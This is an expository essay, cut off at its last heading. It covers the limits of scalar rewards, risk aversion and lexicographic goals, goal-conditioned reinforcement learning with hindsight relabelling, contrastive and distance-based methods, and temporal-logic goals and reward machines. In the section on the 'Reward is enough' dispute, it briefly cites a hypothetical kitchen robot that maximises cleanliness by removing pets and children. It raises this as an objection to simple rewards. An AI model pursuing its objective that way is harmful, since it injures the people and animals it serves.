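A better reply is that the goal itself is odd. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. If a designer objects to LL because its r₂ is −1, it is strange for her to accept LL once luckier runs make up for it. Accepting it can make sense when a fleet of taxis shares an energy budget, but then she should be ranking histories of the whole fleet. This defence is fairly convincing for limits on averages, but it doesn't cover a designer who wants to rule out an outcome in every run.

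### Strict priorities

Suppose the taxi should save time only when doing so does not increase the risk of a crash. Let the reward be 1 for a slow trip, 2 for a fast trip and −M for a crash. A fast trip with crash probability ε has a higher expected reward than a safe slow trip whenever ε is below 1/(M + 2). With M = 998, the agent accepts any crash risk below one in a thousand to save time. A larger M lowers this threshold, but no finite M reduces it to zero.

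A strict priority violates continuity but satisfies the other three classical axioms. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that such preferences still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers. The lists are ordered lexicographically, which means by their first number, with later numbers used only to break ties.

Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives a simple condition under which the list needs exactly two numbers. Some outcome must be so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe option. The safe options must obey all four axioms among themselves, and at least two must differ in value. The first number then tracks the probability of safety, and the second tracks expected utility. If all safe outcomes were equally good, the probability of safety would be enough by itself.

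To split these utilities into rewards for single steps, the theory adds memorylessness, the requirement that the past never changes the order of two futures. For a step e that doesn't end the run, followed by a future τ, the second number is

$$u_2(e\cdot\tau) = p(\tau)\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is the probability that the future stays safe. A step's reward thus counts for less if a crash is likely later.

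Much of ordinary reinforcement learning still holds after this change. As long as the multipliers on later rewards are below 1, every finite problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, never randomises and is best from every starting state. In a constrained problem, the agent may have to randomise, and there may be no state-based policy that is best from every starting state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* attributes the difference to independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy and constrained goals don't.

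Defenders of a single number have a good practical reply, which is that in a finite environment, a large enough crash penalty correctly ranks all policies that never randomise. There are only finitely many of these policies, so the differences in crash risk between them have a smallest nonzero size. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside trivial cases, no Markov reward ranks all policies lexicographically even in one fixed environment, but their result includes policies that randomise, and two of these can differ in crash risk by an arbitrarily small amount. The designer has to know the environment to work out how large the penalty must be, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that a scalar may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

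People may also rarely want a strict priority. A taxi that put avoiding crashes before everything else would never leave the depot. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that aims which can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. A strict priority is more plausible for an agent that should reach its goal as reliably as possible and, among equally reliable routes, take the quickest.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

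An agent that maximises expected return ignores how widely the return varies. Skalse and Abate observe that one might prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. At least two models can represent this preference, and they break different axioms.

One is to maximise the average of a curved function of the total reward, such as its square root. The sure 5 is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. This is still an expected utility, so it satisfies all four classical axioms. It violates the fifth, temporal γ-indifference, because rewards already collected can change which of two futures the agent prefers. If the agent has already collected 100, the sure 5 is worth √105, about 10.25, and the gamble about 10.27, so the agent takes the gamble. Recording the running total in the state solves the problem.

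Some curves don't even need the memory. Take the exponential utility 1 − e^(−αG), where G is the undiscounted total and α is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. For a step with reward r followed by a history h,

$$u(t\cdot h) = (1-e^{-\alpha r}) + e^{-\alpha r}\,u(h).$$

If r is never negative, this is a Markov reward with a discount that varies from step to step, which Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows. Skalse and Abate prove that no curved utility of the return can be expressed as a Markov reward, but they assume a fixed discount below 1.

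The other way to model risk aversion is to subtract a penalty for variance, so that an option scores its mean minus λ times its variance. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the chances are equal and it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. If it chooses the opposite of the first result, its total is always 1 and it scores 1. The second strategy scores higher when λ exceeds 2, so the best choice then depends on the first result. Bowling and colleagues again attribute this to the fifth axiom and say that augmenting the state overcomes the problem.

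This diagnosis looks wrong, or at least incomplete. Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and the second term isn't linear in the probabilities, whereas an expected utility must be. If λ is 2, the score is the mean minus twice the variance, so a certain total of 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 both score 1. Independence requires a half-and-half mixture of the two to be just as good. The mixture gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 2 with probability 0.25, so its mean is 1.25, its variance is 0.1875 and its score is 0.875.

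The variance penalty satisfies memorylessness. Adding the same reward before two futures raises both means equally and leaves both variances unchanged, so their order never changes. The fifth axiom also fails, because it compares gambles, but more memory can't repair a failure of independence. After a first result of 1, an agent that applied the goal afresh would choose 1 again, because a guaranteed total of 2 is better than a guaranteed total of 1. Choosing 0 makes sense only because of what would have happened if the first result had been 0.

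Augmenting the state with the first result does help in a weaker sense, because a reward for choosing the opposite then makes the right policy optimal. But the designer has to find that policy before she can write the reward, and the reward doesn't reproduce the goal's ranking of gambles.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive goals, citing a paradox due to the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so independence forbids this combination of preferences. The argument is right about the Allais choices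 and variance penalties but too broad for risk aversion in general, because an agent that maximises the expected value of a concave utility function is risk-averse and still satisfies independence.

The defender can also question whether anyone should want a variance penalty. With λ = 3, an even chance of 1 or 0 scores −0.25, so the agent prefers a certain 0 to a free chance of winning 1. A designer who wants a cautious agent would probably do better with a curved utility and a running total.

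### Values that may not be comparable

The worry that some values can't be compared challenges the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Abel and colleagues ask how one could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same currency. They also draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball and has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann criticised the axiom for demanding too much of the person who holds the preferences.

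Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between an apple and a banana will choose the apple if it comes with a small coin. Someone who can't compare the walk with the breakfast may still be unable to after a coin is added to the walk. No reward can represent this. If the walk and the breakfast have equal rewards, adding the coin makes the walk better, and if their rewards differ, one is already better.

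An agent that must choose between a walk and breakfast can pick one without thinking it better, even though an observer can always find numbers that fit the choice. But a series of arbitrary picks can leave the agent worse off. With no objection to either trade, it could swap the walk and a coin for breakfast, then swap breakfast for the walk alone, and end up a coin poorer. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse, though its choices then depend on its history.

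I think incomparability is only a minor problem for stating a task, since a designer can leave some pairs unranked and accept any reward that agrees with the rankings she did make. Chang's point even helps her, because a particular task often determines the respect in which to compare things. But the agent will trade values off at whatever rate the reward implies, including one she never endorsed. A reward function is also an inaccurate description of a person who really can't compare two values.

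### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this when they wrote that a single number can encode a weighted mix of aims, different ways of balancing the present against the future, and a preference for or against risk. They set aside multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods as solutions to specialised problems, arguing that a solution to the general problem would cover those too.

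*Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, by Peter Vamplew and eleven colleagues, turns the argument about generality around. A scalar is a list with one entry, so an agent built for lists of rewards can handle single rewards, while the reverse isn't true. This is correct, but an agent with a list still needs a rule for choosing between, for example, more speed and less energy use. If that rule is complete and satisfies the other classical axioms, a single utility function can represent it.

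Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is also mixed. Animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, and even salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors of blood concentration. This is good evidence against a single internal signal. They also infer that one reward signal couldn't combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a reward can depend on the animal's state, including how hungry or injured it is, so the difference in urgency doesn't rule out a single number.

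*Scalar Reward is Not Enough* makes a stronger argument about changing goals. Suppose a taxi can drive fast, for 10 points of punctuality and 6 units of energy, or slowly, for 7 points and 2 units. If the penalty is 0.5 points per unit of energy, driving fast is worth 7 and driving slowly 6. If the penalty rises to 1, the values become 4 and 5, and the taxi should slow down. An agent that has learned the two components separately can work this out at once, while one that has learned only the totals 7 and 6 has to learn again. The example shows that adding up the components discards information the agent may need later, not that a scalar can't express either task. The paper also agrees with Silver and colleagues that some abilities, including knowledge, learning and imitation, don't strictly require several rewards.

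*Reward is enough* gives the example of a kitchen robot that is supposed to develop perception, memory and social skill by maximising cleanliness. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could also get rid of every source of mess, including the pets and the children. The designer can put constraints into the reward, but someone has to think of them, and check them again whenever a new pet or child joins the household. Glukhov thinks conflicts between objectives will probably have to be resolved outside the agent. This is a serious objection to treating a simple reward as a full account of intelligent behaviour. It also applies to lists of rewards, because somebody must choose the entries and decide how to trade them off.

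### Changing how rewards add up

One can also keep the reward for each step but combine the rewards in some way other than summing them. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the maximum, minimum, mean, variance and several other summaries. Suppose one route gives rewards of 3, 3 and 3, another gives 0, 0 and 8, and a third ends after a single reward of 4. Without discounting, the first route is best by sum, the second by maximum, and the third by both minimum and mean.

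The method relies on computing these summaries one reward at a time, working backwards from the end. For the discounted sum, the value at each step is the current reward plus γ times the value of what follows. For the discounted maximum, it is the larger of the current reward and γ times the later maximum. For the mean, the method keeps a running count and sum of the rewards, then divides the sum by the count. The agent learns these quantities with modified versions of standard algorithms, and the designer doesn't have to change the rewards or add to the state.

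Tang and colleagues tried five ways of summarising an agent's rewards in Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft, and averaged the performance measures over four random seeds. The discounted sum produced balanced landings. The maximum led to aggressive thrusting and more failures, and the minimum led to a cautious descent. With the sum minus the variance, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because good landings bring unusually large positive rewards and bad ones unusually large negative rewards, and the variance penalty discouraged both.

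In this experiment, variance means variation between the steps of a single run, whereas the earlier penalty applied to variance in totals across runs. Penalising one can lead to the opposite behaviour from penalising the other. In the game where chance gives 0 or 1 and the agent then chooses 0 or 1, a large penalty on variance across runs favours choosing the opposite of the first result. A penalty on variance within each run favours repeating the first result when λ is above 4. A designer who asks for low variance therefore needs to specify which kind.

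Randomness also makes the new summaries harder to handle. If two independent steps each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected maximum is 0.75, but the maximum of the expected rewards is 0.5. With a sum, the expected total always equals the total of the expected rewards. Tang and colleagues leave treating this problem fully to future work.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) works with the probability distribution of the return, while ordinary methods keep only its average. It adds a "stock" to the state, which is a running account of past rewards like the total that the square-root agent needed. Its applications include expected utilities and trade-offs between expected return and constraint violations. With a suitably designed reward, ordinary reinforcement learning on the enlarged state can handle objectives of this kind.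 Even with the stock, classical dynamic programming can't optimise every objective that the distributional version can.

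## How goal-conditioned reinforcement learning works

The methods in the last section combine rewards differently, but each trains an agent for a single objective. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to reach many target states (goals in the narrow sense) and receives the current target as an input.

### One policy for many targets

A goal-conditioned policy depends on the goal as well as the state, whereas an ordinary policy depends only on the state. In a five-cell corridor, a goal-conditioned policy can step forward from cell 3 when the goal is cell 5 and back when the goal is cell 1. The value functions also take the goal as an input. V(s, g) is the expected return from state s when the agent is pursuing goal g, and Q(s, a, g) is the expected return if its first action is a.

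The corridor needs a few changes here. The agent can start in any cell, the end cells no longer stop the episode, and the agent can wait where it is as well as step forward or back. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else brings 0. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, count the reward once the agent is in the goal state, so in a world without chance a goal d steps away has a value of γ^d. With γ = 0.9, cell 5 is worth 0.81 to an agent in cell 3. (Earlier sections counted the reward one step sooner, which gave 0.9.)

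Before each training episode, the program picks a starting state and a goal. The agent acts for a limited number of steps, and the program stores every step along with the goal. The learning algorithm then uses these records to improve its estimates. If action a led from state s to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a, g) towards

$$\gamma\,V(s', g)$$

where V(s′, g) is the highest current estimate for any action in s′, and V(g, g) is 1. After enough episodes with enough different goals, the agent can take a goal and choose the action with the highest estimate for it.

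*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) traces goal-conditioned policies back to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 paper *Learning to Achieve Goals*. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators, in which a single neural network estimates the values for all goals. The network can generalise to states and actions that the agent has not tried, so the agent doesn't need a separate table of values for every goal.

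An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal, and when it fails, it "receives no learning signal" (*GCHR*, 2025). In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a way for agents to learn from these failures.

### Learning from a failed walk

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the method, hindsight relabelling, with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the learner stores the attempt again with the place the puck went as the goal.

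Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 with cell 5 as its goal and has time for only two steps. It walks to cell 2 and then to cell 3, where the episode ends. If all the estimates start at 0, this walk teaches the agent nothing about goal 5, because every update moves an estimate towards 0.9 × 0. Replaying the same two steps with cell 3 as the goal gives different results:

| Step | Value for goal 5 | Value for goal 3 |
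|---|---|---|
| Forward from cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Forward from cell 1 | 0 | 0.81 |

The step from cell 2 reaches cell 3, the new goal, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The step from cell 1 leads to a cell worth 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent has now learned how to get from cell 1 to cell 3. If the program also relabels the walk with cell 2 as the goal, the agent learns that stepping forward from cell 1 is worth 0.9 for that goal.

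The walk can still become useful for goal 5. Suppose the agent starts a later episode in cell 3 and reaches cell 5, so V(3, 5) rises to 0.81. Replaying the old walk with its original goal now gives a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for the step from cell 2 and about 0.656 for the step from cell 1. The agent can now get from cell 1 to cell 5, although it has never made the whole trip. Researchers call this stitching. A neural network might also generalise from goal 3 to goal 5 before the later episode, since stepping forward is right for both, but it isn't guaranteed to.

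Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a random pattern. A standard deep learning method solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and for up to 50 with it. Fifty bits have about 1.1 quadrillion patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random has practically no chance of reaching the goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a point beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. To make the third task easier to learn, they started half the training episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. On a physical robot, the policy for this task succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with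 noise added to its observations.

Relabelling worked best with states that the agent reached later in the same episode. It also worked better with the plain success-or-failure reward than with rewards for moving the object closer to the target. With the distance-based rewards that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried, the arm solved none of the tasks. Such rewards penalise a push in the wrong direction, and in some experiments the arm learned not to touch the box at all. These results support using target states as training signals, though the comparison covers only fairly simple forms of reward shaping.

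### Mistaking luck for skill

Replaying a walk with a new goal makes sense because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. This reasoning holds for any goal chosen without using the outcome. But hindsight relabelling chooses the goal based on the outcome, which causes problems when the outcome depends on chance.

Suppose the agent can also jump from cell 3. One jump in ten lands in cell 5, and the rest land in cell 1, from where walking to cell 5 is worth about 0.656. For goal 5, a jump is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.656), or about 0.62. Walking is worth 0.81, so the agent should walk. Now suppose that each episode stops after the jump and the program relabels it with the cell where the agent landed. The jumps that land in cell 1 get goal 1, so the relabelled records for goal 5 contain only successful jumps. Jumping therefore appears to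 be worth 0.9, and the agent will prefer it to walking.

Keeping the original goals in the records as well, as Andrychowicz and colleagues do, reduces the error. If the agent jumps 100 times while pursuing goal 5 and 400 times while pursuing other goals, the original records for goal 5 contain 10 successes and 90 failures. Relabelling adds the 50 jumps out of 500 that landed in cell 5. Jumping then appears to work 40% of the time and to be worth about 0.71, which is still too high but no longer higher than the value of walking.

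The program could avoid the bias by relabelling with states unrelated to the outcome. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried something similar, using random states from the whole of training, and it was the least effective of their strategies. Goals drawn from the outcome help the program learn most when its environment is predictable, but they also cause the bias when the environment is random.

### Values as probabilities

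The value of a goal can also be read as a probability. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, define it as

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = g)$$

where the probability depends on the agent's policy and on its first state and action. Imagine that the interaction stops at each moment with probability 1 − γ. The formula then gives the chance that the agent is at the goal when the interaction stops. If the agent walks from cell 1 to cell 3 and waits there, it will be at the goal unless the interaction stops in the first two moments, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is the same number as before. The two definitions differ for an agent that walks through cell 3 and never returns, since its probability of being there at the end is only 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. Under this definition, the agent should reach the goal and also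 stay.

With this reading, a program can estimate the value by recording where the agent goes, and nobody has to write a reward function. Contrastive reinforcement learning does this by turning the estimate into a guessing game. The program picks a state and action from a stored walk, a state that the agent reached later in that walk, and several decoys from other walks. A neural network called the critic gives each candidate a score f(s, a, g), and training reduces

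$$-\log\frac{e^{f(s,a,g^{+})}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

where g⁺ is the state the agent really reached and the sum covers all the candidates. The loss is small when the real future state scores much higher than the decoys.

To see why this produces something like a value, suppose cell 3 makes up 20% of all the later states in the records, but 60% of those that follow a step forward from cell 2 and 15% of those that follow a step back. The network's guesses are most accurate when its scores reflect how common cell 3 is after each action relative to its overall frequency, which is 3 times as common after a step forward and 0.75 times as common after a step back. Both ratios use the same overall frequency, so they rank the actions in the same order as the probabilities do. (The loss doesn't change if all the scores for one state and action rise by the same amount, so Wang and colleagues add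 a small penalty to discourage this.) A second network, the policy, then learns to choose actions with high scores for the current goal.

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) linked these scores to goal-conditioned values. Its critic has one network for the state and action and another for the goal, and the inner product of their outputs corresponds to the value. Wang and colleagues instead use the distance between the two outputs. Their printed formula omits the minus sign needed to make the score rise as the distance falls.

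The contrastive method is also less likely to overrate jumping because of the lucky jump. It compares how often cell 5 follows a jump with how often other cells do, so failed jumps lower its estimate for jumping.

### Values as distances

If the value of a goal d steps away is γ^d, one can work backwards from the value to the distance:

$$d(s,g) = \log_\gamma V(s,g)$$

With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.81 means a distance of 2 steps, because 0.9² = 0.81. If nothing in the environment is random, the best possible value gives the length of the shortest route. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so getting from cell 1 to cell 5 can't take longer than going to cell 3 and then on to cell 5. They needn't be the same in both directions, since dropping off a ledge may take one step and climbing back up may take twenty. Some methods build these properties into the network, so its estimates always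 obey the triangle inequality.

Interpreting value as distance is less natural when outcomes are random. If an action reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise never, the value is 0.45 and the "distance" is about 7.6 steps, although every successful attempt takes one step. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, warn that many methods assume outcomes are not random so that they can use the structure of distances, and that this makes them too optimistic when outcomes are random.

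*Dual Goal Representations* describes a goal by its distance from every state. In the corridor, cell 3 becomes the list 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, its distances from cells 1 to 5, and cell 5 becomes 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Park, Mann and Levine prove that such a list contains enough information for an optimal policy. Under their assumptions, it also leaves out details that make no difference to reaching the goal. For example, two photographs of the same room with different flickering patterns on a screen would have the same list. In practice there are too many states for a complete list, so a network learns a compressed version.

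### How well it works

OGBench, a benchmark built by Park, Frans and colleagues, has 85 datasets from eight types of environment, including mazes, robot-arm manipulation and a drawing task. The agent has to learn from recorded behaviour, without rewards or trying actions itself. Each task then tests it on five goals. The longest task requires a simulated humanoid to walk for about 3,000 steps, and some puzzles need up to 24 separate manipulations.

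With one standard learning algorithm, describing goals by learned distances raised the average success rate across 13 of these tasks from 34% to 41%. The gain was largest on a task with a single cube, where success rose from 52% to 89%. But success fell from 47% to 31% on a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a football. On two puzzles with camera images, it fell from 22% and 65% to zero. Park, Mann and Levine think their method failed on the puzzles because it processes the images of the goal and the current state separately. When they made the ordinary method do the same, its success on both puzzles also fell to zero.

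These results don't settle whether the distances themselves help. Sakib and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by computing the exact distances in several mazes and giving them to the agent in place of the learned ones. In six of nine comparisons there was no clear difference. Exact distances did better in two of the others and worse in one. They also tried replacing the distances with random numbers that identified the goal's maze cell but contained no information about how far away it was. In a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the success rates were:

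| Description of the goal | Success rate | With extra position features |
|---|---|---|
| Raw goal state | 15.7% | 71.0% |
| Learned distances | 32.2% | 83.9% |
| Exact distances | 30.0% | – |
| Random numbers for each cell | 31.9% | – |

The random numbers worked as well as the distances, and all three did about twice as well as the raw goal state. This suggests that the agent benefits mainly from a clear label for the goal's location and makes little use of the distances. The larger gains came from giving the agent its own position as sine and cosine waves of its coordinates, which make nearby places easier for the network to tell apart.

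This is good evidence against the assumption that describing the goal more accurately improves control, but it covers only mazes in which the agent receives its coordinates directly. Sakib and colleagues found that the position features didn't help in manipulation tasks or simpler mazes, and they don't know exactly why the features work. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGR*, also found that the current state matters. They let the description of the goal change with the agent's state, which improved success in all but one of the navigation tasks without images. On manipulation and puzzles, the results were the same as or worse than those of the original method.

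Agents that collect their own experience have made larger gains. Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents on ten simulated tasks and measured how many of 1,000 time steps each agent spent near its goal. Deepening the networks from 4 layers to 64 raised a humanoid's score from about 13 to 649. In a large maze, the humanoid's score rose roughly a thousandfold, from 0.06 to 59, but it still spent 94% of the time away from the goal. The smallest proportional gain was from 215 to 387, for a four-legged robot in a maze.

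Deeper networks also produced different behaviour. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target; with 16, it walked upright; and with 256, it learned to vault over a wall. In one maze, the shallow critic rated places by their straight-line distance from the goal, even with a wall in the way, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the shape of the maze. Wang and colleagues also trained agents only on goals up to 3 units away and tested them on goals up to 6 units away. The 4-layer agents reached only the nearest test goal, while the 64-layer agents sometimes reached the furthest, so they had learned to some extent to combine short trips into longer ones.

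Depth helped only under certain conditions. Standard methods that update values from one step to the next gained nothing from it, even with hindsight relabelling. Wang and colleagues also found little evidence that depth helps contrastive agents on OGBench, where the data are fixed. Another of their experiments may partly explain this. A deep network that learned from a shallow agent's experience did about as badly as a shallow network, because the shallow agent had explored too little.

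### Why distant goals stay hard

Park, Mann and Levine compared six ways of describing goals. In OGBench's giant maze for the four-legged robot, all six had a success rate of 0%. In the large humanoid maze, none did better than 3%.

Discounting is part of the difficulty because it makes distant goals nearly worthless. With a discount of 0.99, a goal 3,000 steps away has a value of about 0.00000000000008, and a step towards it changes that value by only 1%. Any error in the network's estimate will be far larger than that change. A discount of 0.999 raises the value to about 0.05, but each step then changes it by only 0.1%, and errors can still build up over thousands of steps. Many implementations instead give a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, which keeps the values away from zero but leaves the differences between neighbouring states just as hard to detect at long range.

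One remedy is to divide the route to a goal into shorter stages, either by planning through intermediate targets or by having a higher-level policy select them. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that such methods still beat theirs on the hardest mazes. But these targets must be reachable, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) found that most planning agents don't check whether the targets they generate are. Adding a learned check that rejects unreachable targets significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

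### A family of rewards

The agent in these methods still maximises expected return, although researchers often describe the methods as learning without rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues assign each goal its own reward function. Wang and colleagues give their contrastive agents no reward signal, but they define the objective as the discounted sum of a reward for being at the goal. A single Markov reward can even cover every goal if the goal is part of the state. For a combined state (s, g), the reward is 1 when s = g and 0 otherwise. OGBench also has versions of its tasks with a fixed goal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) explains that researchers add the rewards for that goal to the recorded data and then run ordinary reward-maximising methods on it.

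The theorems about what rewards can express therefore still apply to this algorithm. Restricting goals to target states makes the agent's objectives less expressive than reward functions in general. In the corridor, a goal can be one of five cells, or one of 31 non-empty sets of cells if reaching any cell in the set counts as success. A reward function can assign any number to each cell, so unlike a target state, it can make cell 5 good, cell 4 an acceptable fallback and cell 1 a disaster.

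A target state also doesn't specify how to weigh speed against reliability, so that trade-off depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, reaching the target for certain in ten steps is worth about 0.35, while a 50% chance of reaching it in two steps, and otherwise never, is worth about 0.41. The agent will therefore take the gamble, even if the person who set the goal would have preferred the certain route.

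In exchange, the agent can reuse its experience for many goals. If an agent learning only about goal 5 walks from cell 1 to cell 5, it gets information about four starting cells. With relabelling, the same four steps provide information about ten combinations of start and goal, such as cell 1 to cell 2 and cell 4 to cell 5. A hundred-step walk that never revisited a cell would provide 5,050 combinations. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that training on many goals made the robot arm learn faster even when only one goal mattered. If the target changes, the agent may not need further training.

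Some aims don't correspond to any target. Suppose the agent should alternate between cells 3 and 4 forever. If its goal is cell 3, it will go there and wait, and if its goal is "cell 3 or cell 4", it can wait in either. An ordinary Markov reward can express this aim, for example by giving a reward of 1 for stepping forward from cell 3 or back from cell 4. Alternating then has a return of 10, and waiting has a return of 0.

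Alternating between cells 2 and 4 is harder, because in cell 3 the right direction depends on where the agent has just been. A Markov reward can capture this only if the state also records which end the agent visited last. A goal-conditioned agent can alternate if a person or another program gives it cell 4 as a goal, then cell 2 when it arrives, then cell 4 again. The agent's policy can carry out each trip, but the alternation comes from the order in which the goals are sent. To make alternating itself the goal, the designer needs a way to write goals that describe sequences, such as a logical formula or a short program.

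## Goals written as programs and logical formulas

A reward function can produce the right behaviour and still be hard to read, reuse or change. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, object on similar grounds to turning every goal directly into a reward function. They accept that the standard definition is economical, but think it falls short for people who have to specify goals to machines, and for autotelic agents, which set their own tasks to explore and learn. *The syntax and semantics of goals* credits them with the point that one representation of a goal may combine more easily with other goals, generalise better to new situations or let an agent learn faster than another representation of the same goal.

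### Combining goals and combining behaviour

In that paper, David Abel and Mark Ho separate the form of a goal from its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the form and the ranking of policies is the meaning. The choice of form can matter even when the meaning stays nearly the same. Eating out less and cooking at home more are similar goals, but Abel and Ho think the second may be a better starting point for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

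Form also matters when combining goals. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat whose goal may be to get either a big cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the rat starts at (0, 0), with the big cheese at (10, 0), the blue one at (5, 3) and the pink one at (5, −3). The best route for the first goal goes straight to the blue cheese and then straight to the big one. The best route for the second is its mirror image, and both are about 11.7 units long.

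Averaging the two routes point by point cancels their upward and downward parts, so the rat walks straight to the big cheese and misses each small one by 3 units. To get all three cheeses, it should go to the blue one, then the pink one, then the big one, a trip of about 17.7 units. So one has to combine the goals before working out the best behaviour.

Goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't can naturally be combined with the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". Abel and Ho describe work by Tasse and colleagues (2020), who showed that under a few assumptions ordinary rewards can be combined in the same way. If every reward is 0 or 1, for instance, "and" can take the smaller of two rewards, "or" the larger, and "not" can swap 0 and 1. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers a system whose designers built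 a large set of such goals from relations such as being near, on, seeing or holding something. A goal might be "holding the cube and not near the other player".

These formulas describe a single moment, so they can't express the rat's goal of reaching both cheeses. The rat can't be at the blue cheese and the pink cheese at once, so the smaller of the two rewards is always 0. The goal has to be that the rat is at the blue cheese at some time and at the pink cheese at another.

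### Adding time to the logic

Linear temporal logic provides operators for this. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use four of them: next, always, eventually and until. A formula is true or false of an agent's whole infinite run, and the score of a policy is the probability that the formula comes out true. The task "visit A, then B, and never C" becomes

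$$\Diamond(A \wedge \Diamond B)\ \wedge\ \Box\neg C$$

where ◇ means "eventually", □ "always", ∧ "and" and ¬ "not". In words, the agent is at A at some point, it is at B at some later point, and it is never at C.

This formula allows the agent to visit B before A, provided it goes back to B afterwards. A designer who wants to forbid that can add "not B until A". The formula also rules out C for ever, so an agent that finishes the task and steps onto C a year later has failed. If C matters only while the task is under way, the designer can write

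$$\neg C\ \mathcal{U}\ \big(A \wedge (\neg C\ \mathcal{U}\ B)\big)$$

where 𝒰 means "until". The agent must then avoid C until it reaches A, and from there until it reaches B.

Temporal logic can also express the alternating task, which no single target state could capture. In the five-cell corridor, □◇(cell 2) ∧ □◇(cell 4) requires that, however long the agent has been running, it will visit cell 2 again and cell 4 again. The formula sets no time limit between visits, which can be useful. With a discount of 0.9, an agent preferred a 50% chance of reaching its target in two steps to reaching it for certain in ten. If the goal is "eventually reach the target", the certain route scores 1 and the gamble 0.5.

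### Reward machines

In Subramani and colleagues' definition, a reward machine has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them after each step in the environment, and a rule that selects the reward function for each such move. The machine for "visit A, then B, and avoid C until the task is done" needs four internal states:

| Current state | Agent reaches A | Agent reaches B | Agent reaches C |
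|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A visited | Start | Failed |
| A visited | A visited | Finished | Failed |

Finished and Failed are final states. The move to Finished gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. If the agent goes to B, then A, then B again, the machine stays in Start, then moves to the "A visited" state, then to Finished, so the agent receives 1. If the agent goes to A, then C, then B, the machine ends in Failed and the agent receives 0.

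Adding the machine's state to the agent's state makes the reward Markov, as adding memory did in the earlier examples, so ordinary learning algorithms then apply. The designer can also grade the outcomes, for example by penalising C or giving a small reward for reaching A.

Access to the machine can help an agent learn. A step from one cell to the next has the same physical result whether or not the agent has visited A. The learning program can therefore replay the step twice, once with the machine in the "Start" state and once in the "A visited" state, much as hindsight relabelling replays a walk with different goals. It can also stop an episode once the machine enters the "Failed" state, because no later action can earn a reward.

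### What each language leaves out

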